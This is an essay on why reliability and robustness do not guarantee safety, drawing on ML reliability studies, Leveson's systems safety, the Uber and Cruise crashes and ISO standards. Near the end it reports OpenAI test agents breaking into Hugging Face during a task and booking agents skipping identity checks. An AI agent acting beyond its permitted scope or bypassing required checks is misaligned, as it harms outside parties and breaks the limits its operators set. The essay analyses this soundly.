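They tried the method on a simple problem posed by Siemens Mobility, in which a model sorts points in a square into two classes. They divided the square into 62,500 cells and found an average error rate of about 0.30% per cell. When weighted by the operational profile, the rate rose to about 0.49%, because the model made most of its mistakes near the middle of the square, where points were common.

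### The same model with different users

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) later applied this approach to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. They tested several models on two sets of reading questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, answered 90.9% of the yes/no questions correctly but only 55.2% of the multiple-choice questions, which came from high-school tests.

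They then varied the assumed share of multiple-choice questions from 10% to 51.7% to 90%. These shares were illustrative and did not come from records of actual use. A simple weighted average of GPT-4o's scores falls from about 87% to 72% to 59%, while the average for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% and 84%, falls only from about 89% to 85%. The average depends less on what people use a model for when the model is about equally good at everything.

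A language model also has to handle many versions of the same request. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, another old model, by up to 76 percentage points. Someone who tests each task with a single prompt could therefore get a very misleading figure. But the experiment doesn't measure how often bad formats cause failures in practice, since that depends on which formats people use.

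### From reliability to safety

An error rate is evidence of safety only after someone has decided which errors matter. If the points in the Siemens problem represent traffic lights, labelling a red light green could kill someone, while the opposite error mostly causes delay. Dong and colleagues treat "safety" and "reliability" as interchangeable only when discussing the probabilities of safety-relevant failures.

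Accuracy does not distinguish false positives from false negatives, so *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) estimates them separately. Suppose one camera raises nine false alarms and misses one person in 10,000 images, while another raises one false alarm and misses nine people. Both are 99.9% accurate, but the second misses nine times as many people.

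Dong and colleagues also set out a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. They replace the claim "the system is acceptably safe" with the claim that it satisfies all its safety requirements. The developer must then argue separately that meeting these requirements makes the system safe enough, which includes showing that they cover every hazard.

They illustrated this with an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines and power cables. They traced the data passed between its parts and asked what would happen if a value were wrong, missing or late. If the object detector passed a wrong value to the navigation software, the vehicle might come too close to a pipeline or hit it. To prevent this, they proposed setting a minimum reliability for the classifier. They also proposed two measures that don't require a more reliable classifier: using acoustic guidance as a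 second source of information, and having the vehicle keep as far away as possible when uncertain.

Their figure covers only the classifier's choice of label. They left to future work the corresponding arguments for locating objects, detecting them in time and tracking them. A vehicle can classify a pipeline correctly and still hit it because it detected the pipeline too late. They also warned against studying safety without considering the whole system in its context, since a model cannot cause a physical accident on its own.

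Zhao, who co-wrote both earlier works, now explicitly separates reliability from safety. He writes that evidence of reliability can support a safety argument only with additional analysis of hazards. So even this careful version of the argument can't establish safety from reliability and robustness alone.

### Does the specification cover every hazard?

Steimers and Schneider listed complexity as the risk source because they thought the complexity of AI's tasks and environments "inevitably" makes specifications somewhat vague and incomplete. If someone objects that a specification leaves out hazards, Steimers and Schneider can therefore answer that an assessor who uses their list will examine complexity, which causes the problem.

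This answer has some practical value because an assessor who considers complexity will ask which situations the designers failed to anticipate. For example, Steimers and Schneider mention that a model trained to recognise people in photographs from social networks may not recognise workers in protective equipment. They also suggest simplifying the task. A designer could allow a robot arm to grip only certain workpieces instead of telling it not to reach for a human. The model then has to recognise a few known objects rather than people in every posture and kind of clothing.

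But rewriting the specification this way can leave out a hazard. If a worker is holding the workpiece, or standing between it and the arm, the arm could comply fully with the new rule and still hit her. Steimers and Schneider offered the example only to show how to simplify a requirement. A full risk assessment might well catch the problem, but the assessor would have to ask how the arm could injure someone.

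In their answer, Steimers and Schneider also concede that the premise is false for the systems they had in mind. If every specification is incomplete, a system may meet its specification without protecting anyone from the hazards it leaves out. With complexity on the list, an assessor knows to expect such gaps but not where they are. They also wanted manufacturers to monitor their products after sale and analyse accidents, which can fill the gaps, but sometimes only after someone has been hurt.

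One way to defend the premise is to judge a system by what people intended. Avižienis and colleagues judge failures this way, and Pan and colleagues describe reliability as performing an "intended function". By this standard, any injury counts against the arm's reliability, and the claim that reliable systems are safe becomes nearly true by definition. Similarly, if we refuse to call anyone who causes an accident a good driver, no accident record could disprove the claim that good drivers never cause accidents.

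It is not quite true, because intentions can be harmful or narrow. The owner of a camera network may intend it to track political opponents. A designer may intend the arm to stop when someone comes near, but not have thought about the fumes from its lubricant. The fumes count as a failure only if "what was intended" includes a general wish that nobody should be harmed, rather than just what the designer had in mind.

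Making the claim true by definition also makes it hard to apply. Dong and colleagues need to know the right answer for a cell to calculate its error rate, and a tester cannot count departures from an intention that nobody has stated. Pan and colleagues' broad definition of failure avoids some of this difficulty, because testers can check for failures such as unauthorised actions. But it adds safety requirements to the definition of reliability, so it does not show that a system can be made safe without such requirements.

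Steimers and Schneider's definition of reliability does not mention intentions. On that definition, their claim is a substantive one about how systems behave, and they probably did not mean it to be true by definition. Hazards missing from the specification are therefore evidence against it.

### Do reliability and robustness cover all conditions?

The premise holds under the definitions Steimers and Schneider used, because robustness covers any circumstances of use. But no real system is likely to be that robust. Steimers and Schneider expected even a model that generalises very well to respond inappropriately to some states of a complex environment. In practice, whether the premise holds depends on how many conditions the developer can test.

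Suppose the factory wants to be 95% confident that the cart's camera misses fewer than one person in 10,000. As with the robot arm's camera, the factory needs about 30,000 encounters without a miss, because 0.9999^30,000 is about 5%. At 100 encounters a day, that takes about 300 days. A test plan that allows one miss needs about 47,400 encounters.

According to Zhao, this kind of calculation requires each test to be an independent draw from the operational profile, with the system unchanged and an accurate way of recognising failures. Each of these conditions can easily fail:

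- **Rare conditions.** If only 1% of encounters happen in night rain, 30,000 encounters will include about 300 of them. Even if the camera detects everyone in all 300, the factory can be 95% confident only that the miss rate in night rain is below about 1%. Reaching 30,000 encounters in night rain would take about 3 million encounters in all.
- **Repeated tests.** Suppose 30 workers each walk past the camera 1,000 times in the same clothes. In the extreme case where the camera always treats a given worker the same way, the test yields only 30 independent results. These support a limit of about one miss in ten, not one in 10,000.
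- **Overlooked failures.** If the person who reviews the recordings notices only half of the misses, 30,000 encounters without a recorded miss support a limit of only two in 10,000.
- **Changes to the system.** If the developer retrains the network after 20,000 encounters, the factory cannot simply add 10,000 more, because the first 20,000 tested a different model.

Testers can reduce the burden by staging rare conditions more often than they occur and then correcting for this in the calculation. They can also use earlier evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* describes an assessor who starts with beliefs about the two kinds of error, based on evidence from before the classifier went into use, and updates them with operational data. To guard against optimistic assumptions, the assessor considers a range of starting beliefs and uses the one that gives the claim the least support.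 But the method assumes a stable operational profile, and the cart's changed with the seasons.

Tests designed to find weaknesses do not directly produce a reliability figure, and Zhao distinguishes them from tests that represent ordinary use. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

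Developers still can't ignore rare faults. If 10,000 machines run the same software, a fault that occurs on each machine about once in 5,000 years will cause about two failures a year. If each failure could kill someone, removing that fault might matter more than removing a common one that only stops a machine.

Conditions that nobody has recorded are even harder to test. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 values. Even if each value had only ten possible levels, there would be 10^196,608 possible images. Dong and colleagues therefore compressed their images into a few features and tested a sample of cells around images they already had. This sample cannot represent situations missing from those images.

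Dong and colleagues did try to include cells without recorded examples in the version of their method for simpler data. Since nobody had labelled these cells, they treated the model's most common answer within each cell as the right one. This works if the model is usually right in that cell. But if a cell contains only kneeling people and the model's answer is "nobody" 95% of the time, the method treats "nobody" as correct and records an error rate of 5% instead of 95%. They acknowledge that this approach can go wrong in regions where the model performs very badly, and suggest asking people to label such cells.

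The right answer can also change while the inputs stay the same. Steimers and Schneider give the example of a model that uses a distance sensor to judge how close an operator may safely come to a machine. If the factory speeds the machine up, the old distance is no longer safe, although the sensor readings look the same. A test that only alters the readings would not reveal this problem.

### Do the contributing properties conflict?

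Developers often make a classifier more robust through adversarial training, which means training it on inputs that they have deliberately altered to fool it. This can make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Dong and colleagues compared models with and without such training on several tasks:

| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Test error | 2.35% | 2.12% |
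| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Test error | 8.54% | 16.28% |
| Traffic signs seen by a wheeled robot | Average precision, where 1 is best | 0.98 | About 0.81 |

There was no conflict on the digits. On the photographs, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error, yet Dong and colleagues' overall estimate of misclassification still improved because the model handled small changes to the images much better. The wheeled robot lost so much precision that they warned adversarial training could make it less reliable overall. These 2021 results cover a few small models and one training method, so they show that a conflict can occur but not how large it would be in a current system.

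Whether such an exchange is worthwhile depends on the operational profile. Suppose the cart's developer retrains its camera for bad weather. The miss rate in night rain falls from 0.05 to 0.02, but the rate by day rises from 0.0001 to 0.0006. With the original mix of conditions, the overall miss rate rises from 0.00077 to 0.00092. With the extra night shifts, it falls from about 0.0053 to 0.0027. A developer who doesn't know where the cart will run can't tell whether the retraining makes people safer.

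Zhao gives another example from language models, a study by Zhou and colleagues of three older model families. The versions adapted to follow instructions were more often correct and less sensitive to wording, but they declined fewer questions and gave more plausible wrong answers. People checking the answers missed some of the errors.

Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 medical questions correctly, declines 30 and gets 10 wrong. Another answers 75 correctly, declines 5 and gets 20 wrong. The second gives more correct answers, but it may be less safe because it also gives twice as many wrong answers that a patient might act on.

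In Rabanser and colleagues' more recent tests, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, but this may reflect uneven progress rather than a real conflict.

Steimers and Schneider acknowledged a conflict within their list. They wrote that an explainable system is less likely to surprise its developers but often makes worse decisions, so developers often have to compromise between explainability and performance. An engineer can inspect a simple model and remove features that have no causal connection with the result. A complex network may make fewer errors, but its developers may not understand the errors that remain.

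Suppose a factory must choose between a network that misses one person in 10,000 for reasons nobody understands and a simpler model that misses one in 2,000 but that engineers can inspect. If the factory can tolerate one miss in 1,000, it could choose the simpler model. If it can tolerate only one in 5,000, it has to choose the network or add other protection. The requirements for explainability and performance do not settle this choice, so the factory has to decide how much risk to tolerate.

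## Harm without failure, and failure without harm

Nancy Leveson, the safety researcher whom Rushby cited, rejects the argument's remaining premise, that a system harms people only when it fails. In *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2012), she concluded that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". She defines reliability much as the standards do, and safety as the absence of accidents, meaning events that involve an unplanned and unacceptable loss.

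A safe machine need not be reliable. A robot arm with a dead power supply does none of its work, but it also hits nobody. It is harder to see whether a machine that a factory would want to use can be safe without being reliable, or the reverse.

### Two ways to connect the same detectors

Suppose two independent detectors guard the arm. Each misses a person with probability 0.01 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.02 when nobody is there. Someone is present on one occasion in 1,000. The engineer can let either detector stop the arm, or can require both to agree.

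If either detector can stop the arm, it fails to stop for a person only when both miss, but a single false alarm stops it:

- missed person: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001
- false stop: 1 − 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.0396

If both must agree, a single miss leaves the person unprotected, but it takes two false alarms to stop the arm needlessly:

- missed person: 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199
- false stop: 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004

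The table shows the expected errors in a million occasions, 1,000 of them with a person present.

| | Either can stop the arm | Both must agree |
|---|---|---|
| People missed | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| False stops | about 39,560 | about 400 |
| All errors | about 39,560 | about 420 |

Requiring agreement cuts errors by a factor of about 94 but makes the arm 199 times as likely to miss a person. If every wrong decision counts as a failure, the more reliable arm is also the more dangerous one.

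This is consistent with the earlier result that safety, in the dependability sense, is at least as high as reliability. When both detectors must agree to stop the arm, it makes the right decision on 99.958% of occasions and avoids missing a person on 99.998%. When either detector can stop it, the figures are 96.04% and 99.99999%. Safety is higher than reliability under both rules, but the rule that makes the arm more reliable also makes it less safe.

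To measure reliability by counting only the errors that hurt people, engineers first have to ask which errors those are. Someone could argue that they should measure a protective system this way, by counting only the times it fails to detect a person. The arm that either detector can stop would then be both safer and more reliable. Functional safety engineers do something similar when they count only dangerous failures.

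The calculation also assumes that the detectors miss people independently. Suppose that one time in 1,000 when a person is present, the person wears dark overalls that neither detector can see, while each detector's overall miss rate stays at 0.01. If either detector can stop the arm, the system's miss rate rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011. Requiring both detectors to agree is then about 17.5 times as dangerous as letting either one stop the arm, instead of 199 times.

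False stops can also make people less safe. If it checks for people once a minute, the arm that either detector can stop will halt needlessly about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. Workers might start switching the detectors off. If the detectors are off more than about 2% of the times someone is near, this arm will miss more people than the arm that stops only when both detectors agree. So a safe system need not be reliable overall, but an engineer who ignores false stops may lose the protection gained by letting either detector stop the arm.

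### Accidents in which the parts worked

Leveson's evidence that reliability is not enough for safety comes mainly from accidents in which the parts met their specifications. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes one at a chemical plant in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst and cooling water to a reactor. The programmers had instructions that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were.

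One day, the computer had just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. As programmed, it sounded the alarm and left the water at a low rate. The reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air through a relief valve.

A more reliable computer would have followed the same instruction. Leveson pointed out that if the engineers had foreseen the problem, they could simply have required the water valve to open before the catalyst valve.

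NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in a similar way. The spacecraft's legs produced spurious signals when they extended during the descent, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines too early. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to one caused by a part that fails. Nobody was hurt, but the loss also counts as harm under Guide 51, which includes damage to property.

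These examples show that a system made of reliable parts can be unsafe, but not how often this happens, since Leveson chose them to illustrate the point. They also don't show whether a system that is reliable as a whole can be unsafe. *Engineering a Safer World* addresses this with the example of a chemical plant that produces its chemicals very reliably while releasing toxic substances into its surroundings.

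Whether that example works depends on what the plant's specification includes. Leveson distinguishes requirements, which come from a system's purpose, from constraints on how it may achieve that purpose. Producing chemicals is a requirement, and not poisoning the neighbours is a constraint. The plant is reliable but unsafe if its specification includes only the requirements. If the specification also includes the constraint, the plant is unreliable, because it violates the specification every time it releases toxins.

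People can also prevent harm by departing from their instructions. Leveson notes that operators have often averted accidents by ignoring a procedure that was unsafe in the circumstances, whereas operators followed their training in the serious 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. The operators who ignored procedures were less reliable by the standard of those procedures, but they kept people safer.

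Leveson (2020) acknowledges in *Safety III* that reliability was once a better guide to safety than it is now. When most accidents came from parts that broke, making parts more reliable usually made systems safer. In her 2003 paper, she described how makers of commercial aircraft identify hazards, trace them to components and give each component a reliability target. She thought this worked partly because aircraft designs change slowly, which gives engineers time to learn from past accidents. Developers of AI systems often have less time, because they may retrain or replace a model within months.

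### Uber's crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each time it changed, the software ignored her earlier positions, so it could not correctly predict her path.

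The NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. The software might still have used a person's speed and direction to predict that they would cross the road, but only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over, so that false alarms would not cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. At about 43 miles per hour, the car travelled about 19 metres in that second. By then it could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car sounded an alert, planned a gradual slowdown, and hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

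Uber's delay had much the same effect as requiring both detectors to agree before the arm stops. It reduced needless braking but also made the car react later to a real person.

Although the car's software recorded no sensor or system failure during the trip, this is not a clear case of harm without failure, because misclassifying a pedestrian is an error under almost any specification. The operator also failed to do her job of watching the road. The NTSB named her distraction by her phone as the probable cause, and listed contributing factors including Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision, the pedestrian's decision to cross there, and weak state oversight.

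The braking delay is better evidence for Leveson's claim. It worked as Uber had designed it, and more reliable software would have delayed the braking just as long. After the crash, Uber gradually removed the delay and let the car brake hard to make a collision less severe. It also changed the software to account for people crossing anywhere and to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

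Uber knew that pedestrians sometimes crossed away from crosswalks. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally met such pedestrians, and the company trained operators to deal with them. But it had not dealt with the hazard adequately in the software.

### Cruise's crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car hit her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

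Cruise had designed its cars to respond to a collision by pulling over or staying where they were, depending on the circumstances. Pulling over was meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a further crash. Koopman (2024) notes in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that this condition does not guarantee the lowest possible risk, despite its name.

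The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise and identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman took this as a sign that developers have to consider "functional insufficiencies" as well as faults in how they implement a design. However, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent also found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was, wrongly identified which part of the car had hit her and got its own position wrong.

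Cruise itself reported a defect in its driving software. In its *Equipment Recall Report* (Cruise, 2023), which covered 950 units of the software, the company said the software had misclassified the impact as a side collision and therefore commanded the car to pull over. NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, also said the recall was for a software defect.

Exponent's finding makes sense if "failure" means a part broke or a program departed from its design. But Cruise's software was supposed to choose a response partly according to where the impact occurred. If its specification required it to identify that location correctly, it failed even by that standard. The word "defect" on the recall form is weak evidence of failure, because it is part of a heading. Still, Cruise's crash is weaker evidence of harm without failure than Exponent's finding suggests.

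Traffic law provides another standard. Koopman points out that the car more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, because it predicted she would be out of the way in time. California requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or do whatever else is necessary to protect them. The car may therefore have broken the law before either car hit her. It could also have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she was thrown into its lane.

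The car stopped dragging her only because it could no longer drive normally. Her legs made a wheel slip, so the software slowed the car to a stop, without detecting that anyone was underneath. Failing to complete the manoeuvre limited the harm, because the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

It would have been safer for the car to stay still after its first stop and wait for Cruise's remote staff, who connected to it within five seconds of the impact. Koopman suggests that the designers may have wanted to avoid such waits because people had criticised Cruise when its stranded cars blocked traffic. Waiting for help after every collision makes a car less dependable as a taxi, but also less likely to drag someone.

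Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur because of this problem once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, 950 cars each driving 100 miles a day would have one such collision every three and a half months to three years.

The evidence about the crash has limits. Cruise commissioned both Exponent's work and a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Quinn Emanuel left the assessment of the cars' safety to technical experts, and Exponent did not assess Cruise's safety practices. Koopman, who relied on both reports, recommends assuming that they present the company as favourably as possible.

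### Standards for hazards without a malfunction

Carmakers already had a standard for functional safety, ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles. It covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, such as a brake controller that sends the wrong signal. But a driving system can also be dangerous when all its electronics work. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the software that interprets its images cannot recognise someone pushing a bicycle.

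Carmakers and other experts therefore developed ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, which ISO published in 2022. It covers hazards caused by an inadequate specification or by a function that does not perform well enough in some conditions. It also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting an assistance system too much. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger these hazards, reduce the risk from known hazards, and test for undiscovered ones.

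Uber's crash involved both kinds of problem. The design did not properly provide for pedestrians away from crosswalks, which is a gap in the specification. The software also kept changing its classification of the woman, which is poor performance. Someone who agrees with Steimers and Schneider could reasonably call the poor performance a lack of robustness. The gap in the specification is harder to describe that way, because software can fully meet an inadequate specification in every condition.

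ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives more specific guidance on AI in road vehicles. It covers both malfunctions and inadequate performance, and explains how to derive safety requirements for an AI system, how to check that its data is good and complete enough, and what evidence can support a claim that the vehicle is safe. For a pedestrian detector, engineers might have to show that the training and test data include people pushing bicycles, carrying large objects or crossing away from a crosswalk. An assessor could then check this evidence before the car goes on the road.

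### Correct help and the wrong goal

Another difficulty with general-purpose AI is that the same answer can help one person and be dangerous in the hands of another. Suppose a model receives 1,000 identical requests to find weaknesses in a hospital's computer network, each from a user who claims the hospital hired them to test its security. The claim is true in 990 cases, and the other 10 users are attackers. The developer's written rules permit help with authorised testing, and the model cannot check who is telling the truth.

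Suppose 990 genuine testers and 10 attackers send a model the same request. If the model gives all of them correct help, it follows the written rules as well as it can, but the 10 attackers get what they need. The developer intended it to help only the genuine testers, so by that standard it fails 10 times. If it refuses everyone, it helps no attackers but fails 990 genuine testers. Because the requests are identical, getting better at following instructions won't let the model tell the users apart.

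As with the two detectors, the choice with fewer errors may be more dangerous. But refusing is not necessarily safer, because it may leave the hospital with weaknesses that a tester would have found. The developer could instead ask for proof of authorisation, or offer some kinds of help only to organisations it has checked. These measures could protect the hospital without making the model's answers more accurate.

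AI agents can also cause harm when the user is not malicious. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One interpretation is that the agents competently pursued the wrong goal. If breaking in helped them with their task, they were using the skills that make an agent effective, and better skills could have made the attack more successful.

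Others can interpret the incident as a failure to reliably follow the intended specification. OpenAI presumably wanted the agents to complete the test without attacking an outside company, and an agent that reliably followed that intention would have left Hugging Face alone.

People who hold these views can agree on what the agents did and should have done, but the difference between the views matters when someone has to design a test. A tester who counts only completed tasks might record the break-in as part of a success. If a written rule prohibited entering systems outside the test, the same tester would record a violation, much as Rabanser and colleagues did when their booking agents skipped identity checks. But someone has to think about possible harm to outsiders before writing that rule.

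### Which specification counts

The table shows how the choice of specification affects each case.

| Case | Written specification | Intended specification |
|---|---|---|
| The chemical reactor | Harm without failure, because the computer followed its instructions | Failure, because the operators wanted the reactor kept cool |
| Uber's braking delay | Harm without failure, because the delay worked as designed | Failure, because the car was supposed to avoid people |
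| Cruise's pull-over | Failure if the software had to identify the impact correctly | Failure, because the car was supposed to stay still with a person underneath |
| Correct help for an attacker | Harm without failure if the rules permitted the answer | Failure, though the model may have no way to avoid it |
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Failure only if the agents' instructions ruled it out | Failure if OpenAI wanted them to stay within the test |

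If failure means departing from the written specification, several cases contradict the premise that systems harm people only when they fail. These cases stop being counterexamples when failure is judged against the intended specification, provided that the people responsible intended to prevent the harm.

Leveson objects to using intentions in this way. In *Safety III*, she asks whose intentions would count, and argues that an intention stated only after an accident is useless as an engineering goal because the designers could not have worked towards it. Unlike Avižienis and colleagues, she therefore defines failure by what the specification contains.

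Uber's crash shows that people do not always need hindsight to know what was intended. The company already trained its operators to expect pedestrians away from crosswalks, so an engineer could have written that requirement for the software before anyone died. Cruise's crash was harder to foresee in detail, and some of its staff considered it unrealistic to expect the car to track a pedestrian in that situation. But they could have known that a car should not drive off with someone underneath it without predicting the first collision.

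Engineers cannot work out what to build or test from an intention that general. Koopman proposes the more precise rule that after a collision, a car should not move until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, including anyone who might be under it. Testers could put a dummy under a car and check whether the car stays still. If Cruise had written this rule into its specification, the pull-over would have been a failure under the specification too.

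## Safety as an emergent property of the whole system

Leveson argues that safety is an emergent property, which is why accidents can happen even when every part works. But philosophers and scientists use "emergent" to make very different claims, and if the strongest of these were true of safety, no engineer could work out in advance whether a machine was safe.

### Resultant and emergent properties

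The Victorian philosopher G. H. Lewes coined the term "emergent" in *Problems of Life and Mind* (1875). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergence*, he called an effect resultant if it is the sum or difference of its causes. A robot arm's weight is resultant because it is the sum of its parts' weights. He called an effect emergent if it differs so much in kind from its causes that it is neither their sum nor their difference. His examples were mental properties, which arise from neural processes.

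A resultant property can still depend on the system's surroundings. The arm would weigh about a sixth as much on the Moon, but its weight would still be the sum of the weights of its parts.

In 1925 the philosopher C. D. Broad proposed a stricter test, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*. A property of a whole is emergent if it "cannot, even in theory, be deduced" from complete knowledge of the parts, either alone or in other wholes. Broad thought chemical compounds passed this test, though he conceded that later discoveries might prove him wrong. Within a few years, physicists began to explain chemical bonds with quantum mechanics.

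Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, distinguishes two meanings of "emergence". A phenomenon is strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from lower-level facts, even in principle. It is weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the lower-level principles, even if someone could deduce it. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. His examples of weak emergence include a computer system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users, although nobody wrote that number into it.

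Whether a property is unexpected depends on the observer, so *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) uses a different test. The paper defines a property as weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules governing the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step.

Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three living neighbours. These rules determine everything that happens, but Bedau knew of no way to find out whether a five-cell starting pattern called the R pentomino grows forever except to run the game.

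| Kind of property | Can anyone derive it from the parts? | Example | What it would mean for the robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resultant (Lewes) | Yes, by adding or subtracting | Weight | Engineers could test the parts and add up the results |
| Weakly emergent (Bedau) | Yes, but only by simulation | The growth of a pattern in the Game of Life | Engineers would have to simulate the arm, the workers and the hall together |
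| Strongly emergent (Chalmers) | No, not even in principle | Consciousness | No analysis of the parts could ever show that the arm was safe |

By these definitions, Steimers and Schneider's remark implies that safety is a resultant property, or close to one. If safety results from reliability and robustness, and these result from smaller requirements, an assessor who has checked every requirement does not also need to check how they combine. Part of the earlier calculation for the arm fits this view, because the failure rates of the camera, controller and brake add up as weights do.

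The rest of the calculation fits it less well. The number of broken bones also depended on how often workers stepped within reach of the arm, how many of them got out of the way and how fast it moved. An engineer can calculate the result by multiplying these figures, but most of them describe the workers and the layout of the hall, and no test of the camera, controller or brake would reveal them.

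Safety engineers claim that no one can work out from the parts alone whether the arm will break someone's wrist. This claim does not require strong emergence, because the outcome still follows from how the arm and the person move.

### Leveson's argument from interaction

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, call safety "an emergent or system property, not a component property". They give the example of a valve in a chemical plant. An engineer can determine the valve's reliability by examining it, but not whether the plant is acceptably safe. The plant's safety depends on how the valve's behaviour relates to the other parts and often to the plant's surroundings.

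Leveson gives a simpler example in a column for Communications of the ACM. If someone in a large open area points a gun away from themselves and fires, with nobody and nothing nearby, the gun is both reliable and safe. The gun would be just as reliable in a crowded mall, but firing it there would not be safe.

Suppose the gun fires 999 times in every 1,000 pulls of the trigger, and each shot in the mall has a 30% chance of hitting someone. On average, a thousand pulls would hit nobody in the desert and 299.7 people in the mall. A gun that never misfired would hit 300 people in the mall, so making the gun more reliable would make it slightly more dangerous there.

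Robustness does not make this gun safe either, because it fires as well in a mall as in a desert. The maker could specify that it must fire only when nobody is in the way, but that would be a safety requirement.

A defender of Steimers and Schneider might object that guns are a special case because they are made to do damage, while the arm's camera is there to protect people. Leveson accepts part of this, since she says a system's failure to meet its requirements is not the same as a hazard unless safety is the system's only goal. The camera and brake come close to that exception, but the arm as a whole does not, because the factory bought it to move parts. Even air traffic control has to keep flights moving as well as keep them apart.

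Software that is safe in one system can also become dangerous in another. Leveson says that the inertial reference system software was perfectly safe in the Ariane 4 rocket. Reusing it in the Ariane 5 led to an explosion and the loss of the payload. A certificate based on the software's safety in the Ariane 4 would therefore not have been valid for the Ariane 5.

Adding a protective part can also create a new interaction. Dulac and colleagues describe a near meltdown at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. A piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. A part did fail in this case, but the reactor would have been safer without that part.

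The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unfamiliar ways and affect each other quickly. Dulac and colleagues think this is too pessimistic because he considered only one remedy, adding backups. They prefer to remove hazards, for example by replacing a dangerous material with a harmless one, or to simplify the design so that fewer parts can affect each other.

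### Constraints on the whole system

If inspecting the parts cannot show that a system is safe, engineers need another way to make it safe. Leveson proposes starting with the states that the whole system must never enter and turning each one into a constraint on the system's design and use.

This requires a narrower idea of a hazard than Guide 51's "potential source of harm". *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) quotes her definition of a hazard as a system state that will lead to an accident under worst-case surrounding conditions. For the robot arm, one hazard is moving while someone is within its reach, and the worst case is that the person does not get out of the way. The factory cannot control how quickly people react, but it can control whether the arm moves, so the constraint is that the arm must not move while anyone is within reach.

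The next step is to ask how this constraint could be broken. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, in which a person or a program compares the state of some process with a goal and acts on it. Dobbe lists four things that such a controller needs:

- **A goal:** the arm must not move while anyone is within reach.
- **A way to act:** the controller can operate the brake.
- **A way to observe:** the camera shows who is nearby.
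- **A model of the process:** the controller keeps a record of where people are.

According to Leveson, unsafe control most often comes from a controller whose model does not match reality. If the controller has recorded "nobody there" while a technician kneels beside the arm, it will act as if the floor were empty. Its actions can go wrong in four ways: it can start the arm when it should not, fail to stop it, stop it too late, or release the brake too soon. An engineer can look for the causes of each, such as a blind spot in the camera or a supervisor who switches the camera off to meet a deadline.

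People other than programmers can also enforce the constraint, either physically, with a fence, or through management, with a rule that nobody enters the area without locking the brake. Dulac and colleagues use the Zeebrugge ferry accident to show why someone has to oversee all such measures together. The people who decided on the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable did not know how their decisions affected one another, though each decision may have been reasonable on its own.

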